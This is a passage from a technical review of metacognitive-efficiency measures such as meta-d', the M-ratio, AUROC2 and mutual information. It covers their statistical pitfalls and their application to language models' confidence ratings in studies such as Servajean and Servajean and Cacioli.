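A second observer might have a d' of only 1.2 but the same rates of high confidence, 58% on correct responses and 29% on errors. Both observers have a meta-d' of 1.2, so their confidence is equally informative in absolute terms. But the second observer's M-ratio is 1, because their ratings are as informative as a d' of 1.2 allows. Fleming recommends a measure of sensitivity, such as meta-d' or AUROC2, for testing whether a group such as infants has any metacognition at all. The M-ratio is for comparing groups or conditions that may differ in performance.

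Meta-d' does not show why ratings fall short of the ideal. Maniscalco and Lau simulated one possible cause by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence of an observer with d' = 2, after the decision but before the rating. The resulting meta-d' was 1.07. A lapse of memory, a distraction or a poor grasp of the rating scale could produce a similar value.

### Maximum likelihood or hierarchical Bayes

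Maximum likelihood can go wrong when cells of the table are nearly empty. In Fleming's example, the observer wrongly answered "right" with top confidence only once, and in a shorter experiment that count would probably be zero. Researchers often add a small number, such as 0.25, to every cell to remove zeros, but this can bias the result when there are few trials.

Fleming's alternative, HMeta-d, uses Bayesian estimation. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values a parameter might have, and updates it with the counts. The result is a distribution of plausible values instead of a single best one, and empty cells need no correction. The method is also hierarchical, which means that it estimates a whole group of people at once:

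log(M-ratio of one person) = group average + that person's deviation

On a log scale, ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. A person with few trials has little influence on the group average, which pulls their uncertain estimate towards itself. The default prior for the group average is weak, with its central 95% covering M-ratios from about 0.14 to 7.

Fleming compared the methods on simulated groups of 20 people with between 20 and 400 trials each. He knew each group's true M-ratio, so he could count how often a statistical test wrongly concluded that the group's M-ratio differed from the true value. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, maximum likelihood produced far too many false positives. It tended to underestimate the M-ratio when d' was low and overestimate it when d' was high, and averaging over 20 people doesn't remove an error they all share. HMeta-d kept false positives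 under control with as few as about 50 trials per person. It also recovered true ratios well away from 1, so its advantage did not depend on a prior centred on the true value.

Fleming also reanalysed an experiment in which 7 patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex and 19 healthy people judged which of two patches contained more dots. The M-ratio estimated with HMeta-d was lower for the patients, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The estimate was less certain for the patients than for the healthy group, as expected with only seven people.

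The hierarchical method makes each person's estimate depend on the rest of the group, so Fleming warns against entering these estimates into an ordinary t-test, which requires independent values. Guggenmos adds that hierarchical estimates from separately fitted studies are not comparable, since each fit pulls its estimates towards a different average. Neither problem arises for a single language model with thousands of trials, because there is no group to borrow information from. The choice between Bayesian estimation and maximum likelihood also matters much less in that case.

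### Three language models on three tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) fits meta-d' to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. In the sentiment task, the model judged whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative. In the source task, it judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the missing-word task, the researchers took sentences containing "the", deleted one "the" with probability one half, and asked the model whether the word was missing.

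The researchers put each sentence in a new conversation and asked the model for its answer and a confidence from 1 to 5 in a single prompt. Each estimate used 10,000 sentences, or 20,000 in the sentiment task, where errors were rarer. The researchers used the single-observer version of Fleming's Bayesian fit.

| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
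| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

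All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, but not all are precise. The 95% interval for Mistral on the missing-word task runs from 0.58 to 0.81, even with 10,000 trials.

Across the nine rows, AUROC2 has a rank correlation of 0.9 with d', so a drop in AUROC2 can be mistaken for a model's loss of insight into its own errors. GPT-5's AUROC2 drops from 0.87 on the sentiment task to 0.73 on the source task, but its M-ratio is almost the same on both. The drop therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-5 made worse use of the information it had.

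Differences in d' may not account for the whole correlation. The models used the full confidence scale only in the sentiment task, and Mistral used almost only two ratings in at least some of the others. Coarse ratings create ties, which lower AUROC2, as in the worked case, so some of the drop probably comes from how the models used the scale.

Within each task, AUROC2 and the M-ratio mostly lead to the same conclusions about the models. Both rank DeepSeek last on the sentiment and source tasks and GPT-5 first on the missing-word task. Someone choosing between these models for one task could therefore have used AUROC2 instead of the M-ratio with little effect on the choice.

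Servajean and Servajean had to vary both the model and the task to find a case in which AUROC2 and M-ratio contradict each other. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the source task (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). The difference in AUROC2 is beyond doubt, but the difference in M-ratio is less certain. Judging by the published intervals, Mistral's M-ratio is about 11% higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 22%. This is also one of 36 possible pairs, and the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only when testing AUROC2. The pair illustrates how the two measures can disagree, but GPT-5's steady M-ratio across tasks is better evidence that correcting for task performance matters.

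In the sentiment task, the least confident answers from DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time. These answers made up under 2% of trials, and signal detection theory can explain their low accuracy. If the type-1 criterion is off-centre, some evidence close to it slightly favours one answer but falls on the other answer's side. The language model then gives the less likely answer with low confidence. The fit holds the relative criterion fixed, so the ideal observer has the same bias. An M-ratio of 1 would therefore not mean that the decisions themselves were the best possible.

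The researchers also tested whether the models move the criterion when the stakes change. They repeated the tasks without confidence ratings and, in some prompts, warned the model that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.03 without a warning, −1.43 with a warning about one answer and 0.77 with a warning about the other. Each warning made GPT-5 more reluctant to give the risky answer. The other models' criteria usually shifted in the right direction too, but often by much less. DeepSeek's criterion on the sentiment task ranged only from 0.14 to 0.31.

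In a few cases the warning also changed d'. For GPT-5 on the missing-word task, d' differed by 41% between the prompt without a warning and one of the prompts with a warning. Prompt wording can therefore affect the M-ratio through both the criterion, which enters the fit as c', and d', which divides meta-d'.

### Whether dividing by d' removes its influence

The M-ratio is supposed to stay the same when only the task's difficulty changes. Guggenmos tested this with the Confidence Database, a public collection that then held 145 studies. He kept the 1,757 of 6,912 people who had done at least 400 trials of a two-choice task with a d' above 0.5.

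A simple correlation between the M-ratio and d' would be misleading, because d' is also the denominator of the M-ratio. If someone's d' comes out too high by chance, their M-ratio comes out too low, and the two appear to be related even if they aren't. Guggenmos avoided this by assigning each person's trials alternately to two halves, then calculating d' from one half and the M-ratio from the other.

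The M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of d', with a standard error of 0.03. Raising d' from 1 to 3 would lower it by about 0.16, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek on the sentiment task. Those two models had the same d' on that task, so d' can't explain their gap, but a gap of this size between tasks of different difficulty would be hard to interpret. The slope was measured in people, and it is unclear whether it applies to language models. In the nine results above, the M-ratio tended to rise with d' (rank correlation 0.45), but with so few values this could easily be due to chance.

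Some variants of the measure did worse. Subtracting d' from meta-d' instead of dividing by it gave a slope of −0.17. A negative slope makes sense because someone who picks ratings at random has a meta-d' of 0, so the difference is −d', which falls as they get better at the task. Hierarchical estimates had a slope of −0.19. The logarithm of the M-ratio had almost no slope (0.01), but its distribution was heavily skewed, and a rank correlation still showed a slight decline when Guggenmos pooled people across studies.

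Guggenmos calculated the M-ratio for simulated observers who report their probability of being correct with random error. With a moderate amount of error, the M-ratio was near 0 when performance was near chance, rose as the task became easier, and declined slightly once d' exceeded about 2. He points out that such results depend on the assumed model of confidence. In Maniscalco and Lau's simulation, the noise affects the evidence instead of the reported probability, and the M-ratio is about 0.5 whether d' is 1 or 2. One therefore can't say how strongly the M-ratio depends on d' without knowing where error enters a system's confidence, which is usually unknown.

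Real training could have the same effect as an easier task. Guggenmos describes an experiment by Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2019) in which several days of practice on a perceptual task reduced the noise in people's perception, and their metacognitive efficiency went down. A language model that improves at a task might similarly get a lower M-ratio without becoming worse at judging its answers.

Other psychologists share these doubts. Servajean and Servajean list several studies that dispute the M-ratio's independence from d' and from confidence bias, including a 2023 paper by Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner on measures of metacognitive efficiency. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the broadest test, comparing 17 measures. It found all of them valid and most similarly precise, but many depended strongly on task performance.

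Rahnev nevertheless considers the M-ratio a good default, according to Servajean and Servajean. One alternative he proposed divides the observed AUROC2 by the value expected from the observer's signal detection parameters. In the case with 1,000 trials, the observed area is 0.645 and the ideal observer's is 0.72, so this ratio would be about 0.89. It can't be compared directly with the M-ratio of 0.6 because the two have different scales. If the observer's confidence carried no information, the area would be 0.5 and this ratio would be 0.69, while the M-ratio would be 0.

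None of the measures avoids the problem, so Guggenmos recommends including type-1 performance in the statistical analysis, again estimating d' and the M-ratio from separate trials. But if people who are better at a task really are better at judging their own performance, this adjustment removes part of a real difference.

### Confidence bias and repeated measurement

The M-ratio handles confidence bias better. Rahnev found that the measures he tested depended only weakly on the general tendency to give high or low ratings. Two versions of the noisy observer from Maniscalco and Lau's simulation show why one would expect this. If the first reports high confidence whenever the noisy evidence is more than 0.5 from the centre, and the second only when it is more than 1.5 away, the first is highly confident on about 69% of trials and the second on about 39%. Yet meta-d' is about 1.1 for both. Extreme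 criteria can still cause problems in short experiments, because they leave some cells of the table nearly empty.

The M-ratio is more repeatable with more trials and higher accuracy. Guggenmos simulated two sessions for each of 100 observers and correlated their M-ratios. With 400 to 600 trials per session, the correlation was about 0.8 at 80% accuracy and about 0.4 at 60%, where many correct responses are lucky guesses. With 250 trials and 60% accuracy, it was 0.2.

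Guggenmos split each person's trials in the Confidence Database into two halves and correlated the M-ratios from each half. The correlation was at most 0.6 when each half had fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. In the shorter studies, a person's M-ratio in one half was typically no closer to their M-ratio in the other half than to the average of everyone else's. He recommends at least 400 trials and an accuracy of around 80%.

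He calls this test–retest reliability, but the two halves are alternating trials from the same set, so the correlation can't show whether a person's M-ratio stays the same from one day to another. Rahnev reports the two kinds of reliability separately, and found very high reliability between halves for all 17 measures but poor reliability between sessions for most of them. A long session can therefore give a precise M-ratio for that session without giving an equally good estimate for the person in general.

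It is easy to collect thousands of trials from a language model, which makes sampling error small. The closest equivalent of another session is probably a change in procedure that shouldn't affect the result. Servajean and Servajean mention several changes that might affect their results, such as submitting sentences in batches, asking for confidence in a separate prompt, or changing the number of confidence levels. They did not test these changes, so their narrow intervals describe only how each model behaved under one procedure.

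The timing of the confidence rating seems to matter for people. Across the studies in the database, the average correlation between halves was 0.83 when people gave their choice and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated confidence afterwards. The studies differed in other ways too, so timing may not be the only cause.

### When one curve is wider than the other

The standard fit assumes that both bell curves have the same width. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose leftward curve was only 0.7 times as wide as the rightward one. The observer based choices and ratings on exactly the same evidence, so the M-ratio should have been 1. The standard analysis gave a d' of 1.7 and a meta-d' of 1.47, for an M-ratio of 0.86, which a researcher would have mistaken for a small metacognitive deficit.

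The error is larger when meta-d' is fitted separately to each response. Meta-d' was 1.05 for "left" and 2.40 for "right", giving M-ratios of 0.62 and 1.41. On the "right" side, the wide rightward curve extends far beyond the narrow leftward one, so responses based on strong evidence are almost always correct, and confidence separates correct responses from errors very well. On the "left" side, the curves overlap more, and confidence separates correct responses from errors less well.

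Ratings alone are not enough to detect unequal widths and correct for them. Maniscalco and Lau also simulated curves of equal width and added noise only to the ratings of "left" responses. A model with unequal widths and no such noise fitted the choices and ratings closely, with a width ratio of 0.75. The same data could therefore come from unequal widths in the evidence or from poor monitoring of one response. Fleming advises researchers to assume equal widths unless they have independent evidence about the widths.

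The assumption of equal widths is doubtful for the missing-word task because the task is to decide whether a word is present or absent. Showing two stimuli together makes the assumption more plausible. For example, a researcher could give a language model both versions of a sentence and ask which one lacks a "the". For human experiments, Servajean and Servajean also cite a 2026 paper by Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau on using response times to correct for unequal widths.

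### Ratios above 1

An M-ratio above 1 implies that the ratings contain more information than the decisions did, but the cause is often only estimation error. Even among people with at least 400 trials in Guggenmos's sample, 4% had a ratio above 1.5 and 2.4% had a negative one. In studies with fewer than 200 trials, the figures were 10% and 4%. For studies with fewer than 600 trials, he suggests replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1.6 with 1.6, limits that are equally far from the median of 0.8.

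A ratio above 1 can also be real. Fleming mentions people who keep processing the stimulus after answering and notice a mistake too late to correct it. A language model could do something similar if it answered, reasoned further in writing, and then gave its confidence.

When a two-label classifier takes both its label and its confidence from the same softmax output, no information can be lost or added between the decision and the rating. An M-ratio other than 1 would then reflect sampling error, or evidence that doesn't follow two normal distributions with equal variance, rather than good or bad self-monitoring.

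Mixing easy and hard items can also raise the ratio. Guggenmos warns about this in experiments that keep adjusting the difficulty to hold accuracy constant, and it is likely to be a bigger problem for machine benchmarks. The system in the earlier example answered 99 of 100 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones correctly, with one confidence value for each group. If each question has two possible answers and the system has no bias, its accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to a d' of 1.65. Confidence is high on 62% of correct answers but on only 2% of errors, and an ideal observer would need a d' of about 3.2 to match that. The M-ratio is therefore about 2, even though the system's confidence only separates easy questions from hard ones.

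The sentences Servajean and Servajean used must have varied in difficulty too, since some reviews are plainly positive and others are ambiguous. The M-ratios they reported, 0.65 to 0.90, may therefore be higher than the same models would get on sentences that were all equally hard. Fitting meta-d' separately to groups of sentences of similar difficulty would show how much higher, provided each group still contained enough errors.

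## Measuring confidence when answers are multiple-choice or free-form

Most benchmarks for language models offer four options or ask an open question, such as "Who painted *Guernica*?", rather than asking for a choice between two answers. AUROC2 works with both formats because it requires only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer. Meta-d' also requires a record of which of two stimuli was shown. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that measures based on signal detection usually require restricted response formats or outside judgments of correctness, which makes them harder to extend to open-ended text.

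### What the fit takes from the two stimuli

In the moving-dots task, a wrong "right" response can only come from a leftward trial. Its evidence therefore comes from the leftward distribution, and the signal detection model can predict how often that evidence will pass the confidence criterion. The choices alone determine d', so the M-ratio compares the confidence ratings with a measure that doesn't depend on them.

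With four options, there are three possible wrong answers, and some are more tempting than others. A single distance d' can be defined only by assuming that all three are equally tempting. The question about *Guernica* has no second stimulus, so it has no false-alarm rate or type-1 criterion, and accuracy is the only type-1 result left.

### When correctness stands in for the stimulus

One way to fill the gap is to treat "correct answer" and "wrong answer" as the two stimuli, and high and low confidence as the two responses. The usual formula then gives

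d' = z(P(high | correct)) − z(P(high | wrong))

A d' computed from confidence ratings for correct and incorrect answers is a type-2 d'. It measures how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, not how well the model performs the task. If meta-d' is estimated from the same ratings, the M-ratio divides one summary of those ratings by another.

The table compares the system that rated 150 answers from 1 to 4 with a system whose ratings are much less informative. Suppose a researcher computes d' by counting ratings of 3 and 4 as high, and meta-d' by counting only 4 as high.

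| | Informative ratings | Poor ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers rated 3 or 4 | 70% and 30% | 70% and 60% |
| "d'" | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Correct and wrong answers rated 4 | 40% and 10% | 40% and 30% |
| "Meta-d'" | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| "M-ratio" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| AUROC2 | 0.75 | about 0.57 |

Both systems appear to monitor themselves almost perfectly. If the researcher used the same cut for both quantities, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every system whose ratings carried any information.

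The ratio can still differ from 1, but for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of different widths. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) then gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the wrong-answer curve divided by that of the correct-answer curve. If the slope is 0.78 and the separation is 1.00 at a cut that half the wrong answers pass, a stricter cut that 16% of them pass gives a separation of 1.22. The "M-ratio" is then 1.22 or 0.82, depending on which cut supplies the numerator. With a slope of 1.18 and the same separation at the first cut, the stricter cut gives a separation of 0.82. Slopes like these occur in practice, so models may differ in this ratio only because their score distributions have different shapes.

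The separation between a model's confidence on correct and wrong answers can also differ greatly from its sensitivity on the task. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured both for three open models. He calculated the separation from the token log-probabilities of their free-form answers, and the task sensitivity from 2,000 of the same questions rewritten with four options. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the two values were 1.39 and 3.31, and the average gap was 1.9. Part of the gap probably arises because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, but there was no strong reason to expect the two values to agree.

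### A d' of about 2 for every model

In Dai and Wang's study of confidence scales, the formulas for d' and meta-d' both condition on correctness. The d' formula splits the ratings at "the model's own Type-1 decision criterion", and the meta-d' formula splits them at 90% or 95% of the scale. The study uses three question sets: the four-option MMLU, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and GSM8K, in which the model works out a number. None of these provides a two-choice criterion in the usual sense.

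Dividing meta-d' by the M-ratio gives the d' they used. The table does this for the usual 0-to-100 scale. The values are averages over the three question sets, so the last column is approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Implied d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.84 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
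| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.79 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 1.97 |

The implied d' hardly varies, although accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. Averaging doesn't explain this, because on TruthfulQA alone Qwen3-30B got 58% right and GPT-5.2 got 74%, yet both have an implied d' of about 1.9. Dividing by a near-constant can't correct for task performance, so these M-ratios are roughly half of meta-d'. The paper also doesn't say where the type-1 criterion lay, so it is unclear how the calculation produced a d' near 2 each time. These M-ratios are not comparable with those from the two-choice tasks of Servajean and Servajean.

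Much of the study doesn't depend on d', including its findings that ratings crowd onto a few values and that the scale affects how much they do. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, compared with 61% on the 0–20 scale, although such multiples make up similar shares of the two scales (21% and 24%). The entropy of its ratings rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits.

The claim that the 0 to 20 scale is better is less secure. Every model had a higher meta-d' on it, by 0.08 for GPT-5.2 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14) and 0.12 for Qwen3-30B (0.05 to 0.19). The advantage in M-ratio held at different temperatures in two models and with different prompt wording in one. But this meta-d' is a type-2 d' computed at a single cutoff, so it changes with bias and with where the cutoff falls among the available ratings. AUROC2 doesn't require choosing a cutoff, but Dai and Wang report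 it only for the 0 to 100 scale.

The reported calibration error is also lower on the scale from 0 to 20, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the binning method. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU was 0.082 on the longer scale and 0.054 on the shorter one. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the errors were 0.051 and 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's difference likewise shrank from 0.033 to 0.003. The shorter scale makes models spread out their ratings, which probably helps by breaking ties, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

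The position of the cut raises a similar doubt about another experiment, in which Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and the other models' ratios fell too. The models kept using numbers near the top of the scale. A rating of 95 is 95% of the way up the original scale but 87.5% of the way up the shortened one, so with the cut at 90%, it counts as high confidence on the first scale and low confidence on the second. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 on 42% of questions when the scale started at 0. Some of the drop may therefore come from reclassified ratings, in addition to any loss of information.

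### Metacognitive information

A measure that suits these tasks better should use correctness without pretending that it is a stimulus. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is the amount by which knowing the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

metacognitive information = H(correctness) − H(correctness | confidence)

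H is entropy in bits. The second term is the entropy of correctness at each confidence level, averaged over the levels. Dividing the result by H(correctness) normalises it to a range from 0, when confidence gives no information about correctness, to 1, when confidence fully determines it. The formula does not require normal distributions or two stimuli.

The 150 answers again serve as an example. Two thirds were correct, so H(correctness) is 0.918 bits.

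| Rating | Answers | Share correct | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 89% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 35 | 57% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 30 | 33% | 0.92 |

The average remaining entropy, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.781 bits. The metacognitive information is 0.137 bits, or 0.15 after normalisation. This normalised value goes with an AUROC2 of 0.75, so it is not as poor as it may look.

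Dayan considers it an advantage that the measure increases when a system uses more confidence levels correctly. If the system could report only "high" (for 4 and 3) or "low" (for 2 and 1), the normalised value would drop to 0.12. Researchers should therefore compare systems on the same confidence scale.

Mutual information ignores the order of the ratings. A system that gave a 1 to every correct answer and a 4 to every wrong one would get a perfect normalised score of 1, but an AUROC2 of 0. One should therefore check that accuracy rises with confidence before interpreting the value. Small samples also inflate the estimate. Randomly shuffling the 150 ratings among the answers would still give about 0.014 bits on average, because the four success rates would differ by chance. A permutation test repeats this shuffle many times to show how much of an observed value could arise by chance.

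The more serious limit concerns accuracy. Dividing by the entropy of correctness doesn't give a measure of efficiency in the same sense as the M-ratio, although it resembles the M-ratio's division by d' and some authors call the result efficiency. The ideal observers from the two-choice task all use all the available evidence, so a measure of efficiency should give them equal scores, and this one doesn't.

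| d' | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Normalised metacognitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The normalised value is more than five times as high for the third observer as for the first. It is the share of uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove. Measuring efficiency would also require comparing that share with the largest share the evidence allowed.

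Meyen, Göppert and Schrenk address this in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* by deriving tight bounds on the information measure and using them to normalise it. They call the result relative metainformation and describe it as a step towards separating metacognition from accuracy, but acknowledge that difficulties of interpretation remain.

*Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) tests the information approach on people who match faces. It treats confidence as a message in a communication system, with stimuli, an "actor" who responds to them and a "rater" who judges the responses. The information shared by the stimuli and the responses describes the actor's performance, and the rater's accuracy depends on the information the rater shares with the actor. In face matching, as in the moving-dots task, the experimenter controls the stimuli and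 knows what they are. Success in face matching is encouraging for the measure but can't establish how the measure behaves with free-form text, where even the correctness labels may be in doubt.

### Three versions of one study

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli asked three models 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers. (Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to pick less probable tokens.) A follow-up study added a fourth model, Gemma-2, bringing the total to 224,000. All four models are small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the confidence score was the average token log-probability. The follow-up has had three versions, and its conclusions changed substantially between them.

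The first version reported M-ratios. The second withdrew them because free-form questions lack a two-choice decision, and used normalised metacognitive information instead. It also reported that on TriviaQA, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. Mistral was the least accurate and had the highest metacognitive information, at 0.328, while Gemma-2 was the most accurate and had the lowest. A plausible explanation was that a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to detect.

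The third version traced most of the pattern to the program that marked the answers. The original program compared each reply with a list of accepted answers, allowing for small spelling differences. A reply such as "The painting was made by the Spanish artist Pablo Picasso in 1937" could be marked wrong for not matching "Pablo Picasso". This penalised wordy models, and Mistral was the wordiest of the four.

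There was already a sign of this problem in the earlier study, where Cacioli had people check a sample of 1,200 marking judgments. The rate of wrong answers marked as correct was only 1.3%, but the rate of correct answers marked as wrong was 30.1%. He judged this harmless to comparisons between conditions, because a model that gives a long answer to a question at one temperature will do so at the others. That is reasonable for comparing temperatures within a single model, although even there the answers can change. It doesn't cover comparisons between models, which differ in how much they write.

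Marking errors of this kind can distort AUROC2 as well as lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. One in five answers is long, among right and wrong answers alike, and long answers always get low log-probability scores while short ones get high scores. The score carries no information about correctness, so AUROC2 is 0.5. Now suppose the marking program rejects every long answer.

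| | High score (short) | Low score (long) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 480 | 0 |
| Marked wrong | 320 | 200 |

The model's accuracy appears to be 48% instead of 60%, and its AUROC2 rises to 0.69. The score seems to detect errors but actually detects long answers. A biased marker can therefore create the pattern in the second version, where one model looks both less accurate and better monitored.

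For the third version, Cacioli changed the marking to recognise an accepted answer contained in a longer reply, and compared the results with 1,830 human judgments. The earlier marking had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points. The model's metacognitive information fell from 0.328 to 0.206, which moved it from first place to third.

After correction, normalised metacognitive information on TriviaQA ranges from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral in between. Its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, but with only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. Gemma-2 has the least informative confidence on both datasets, while the order of the other three models changes. The ideal observers' information rises with accuracy, but this effect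 can't explain Gemma-2's low value on TriviaQA, because Gemma-2 was more accurate there than either Llama model.

AUROC2 and metacognitive information rank the four models in the same order on both question sets. Correcting for entropy did not change the ranking, even on Natural Questions, where the entropies of correctness differed by 23%.

The subject of the question also mattered. Science and technology was the weakest of six subject areas for every model, although Gemma-2 scored almost as low in geography (0.084, against 0.079 in science and technology). The strongest area was pop culture for three models and sports for the fourth. Lowering the temperature made the models more accurate, but between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, metacognitive information varied by at most 0.03 for three models and by 0.10 for the base model.

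Even these results are provisional. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected marking program rejected were right, and this rate still varied between models by a factor of 2.4. Better marking could change the order of closely ranked models again.

Cacioli's companion experiment on quantisation, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, is affected too. Cacioli tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions at two levels of precision and compared M-ratios for four subject areas. From the lower precision to the higher, the M-ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.54 for arts and literature and fell from 1.21 to 0.80 for geography. The rank correlation between the M-ratios at the two levels was 0.00, but the order of the areas by AUROC2 was the same at both.

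This was reported as a restructuring of the model's metacognitive efficiency. If correctness stood in for the stimulus here too, a simpler explanation is that the M-ratio varied around 1 with the shape of the score distributions and sampling error. The stable AUROC2 order supports this explanation, although four areas would match in order by chance one time in 24. Marking errors could still affect the AUROC2 values, and because the same model answered the same questions both times, biased marking might even help keep the order stable. The recommendation to prefer AUROC2 to the M-ratio for this purpose is better supported than the claim about efficiency.

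### Converting questions to two choices

Researchers who want an M-ratio can change the task instead of the measure. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Guoqing Wang and colleagues (2025) called Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, or DMC. Their experiments turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones and collected a confidence rating for each answer. The measure is

MC = d* / d̂

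Here d̂ is the estimated sensitivity on the task, and d* serves as meta-d'. When the task includes a real two-choice decision, the numerator and denominator no longer have to come from the same ratings.

But the result applies to the converted questions, and conversion can change a model's apparent self-monitoring. Suppose a model can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two. It gets half the questions right and has the same confidence in every answer, so its AUROC2 is 0.5. A researcher then converts each question by pairing the correct option with one of the three wrong options at random. In two thirds of the pairs, the model can rule out the wrong option, so it answers correctly with high confidence. In the rest, it guesses with low confidence. Accuracy rises to 83% and AUROC2 to 0.90, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

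AUROC2 differs between formats partly because the number of options determines how many guesses succeed. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest, with high confidence in the answers it knows and the same low confidence in every guess. With two options, about 20 guesses succeed and AUROC2 is about 0.88. With four options, about 10 succeed and AUROC2 is about 0.93. If the questions are free-form and no guess succeeds, AUROC2 is 1. Successful guesses lower AUROC2 because they are correct answers with the same low confidence as the errors.

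| Format | Lucky guesses | Total correct | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 20 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Four options | 10 | 70 | 0.93 |
| Free-form, where guesses always fail | 0 | 60 | 1.00 |

The model's monitoring is as good as possible in all three rows. A higher AUROC2 on a free-form benchmark than on a multiple-choice one is therefore weak evidence that a model monitors itself better when it writes its own answers.

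The ratio of observed to expected AUROC2 faces the same obstacle as the M-ratio, because the expected value comes from d' and the criterion. For multiple choice, there is a partial way round. If the evidence for the correct option comes from a bell curve d' above the curve for each wrong option, and the observer picks the option with the strongest evidence, then with m options

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

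where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Cacioli used a formula of this kind to turn four-option accuracy into d'. One could go further by simulating an ideal observer with that d', giving each choice a confidence equal to its probability of being correct, and computing the AUROC2 to expect.

Converting accuracy on m-option questions to d' requires strong assumptions: the wrong options are equally tempting, the observer favours no position in the list, and all questions are equally difficult. The conversion also becomes unstable when accuracy is high. In Cacioli's results, d' rose by 0.94 as accuracy went from 80.4% to 94.5%, or about 0.07 per percentage point. It rose by another 0.46 between 94.5% and 97.5%, or about 0.15 per point. The formula doesn't work for free-form answers because they have no fixed m.

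### Measuring what abstention gains

Selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer when its confidence is low, leads to measures that need no theory of the decision. One is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which for n answers without ties is

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the k most confident answers) / k

with k running from 1 to n. If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is 0.20. If the error in third place moves to first, the area jumps to 0.50, because that error now counts in every set of accepted answers. AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by n instead of k, would rise only from 0.16 to 0.24.

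A simpler measure is the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers. In the corrected version of Cacioli's follow-up study, accuracy on TriviaQA rose when a model gave only those answers.

| Model | All answers | Most confident half | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

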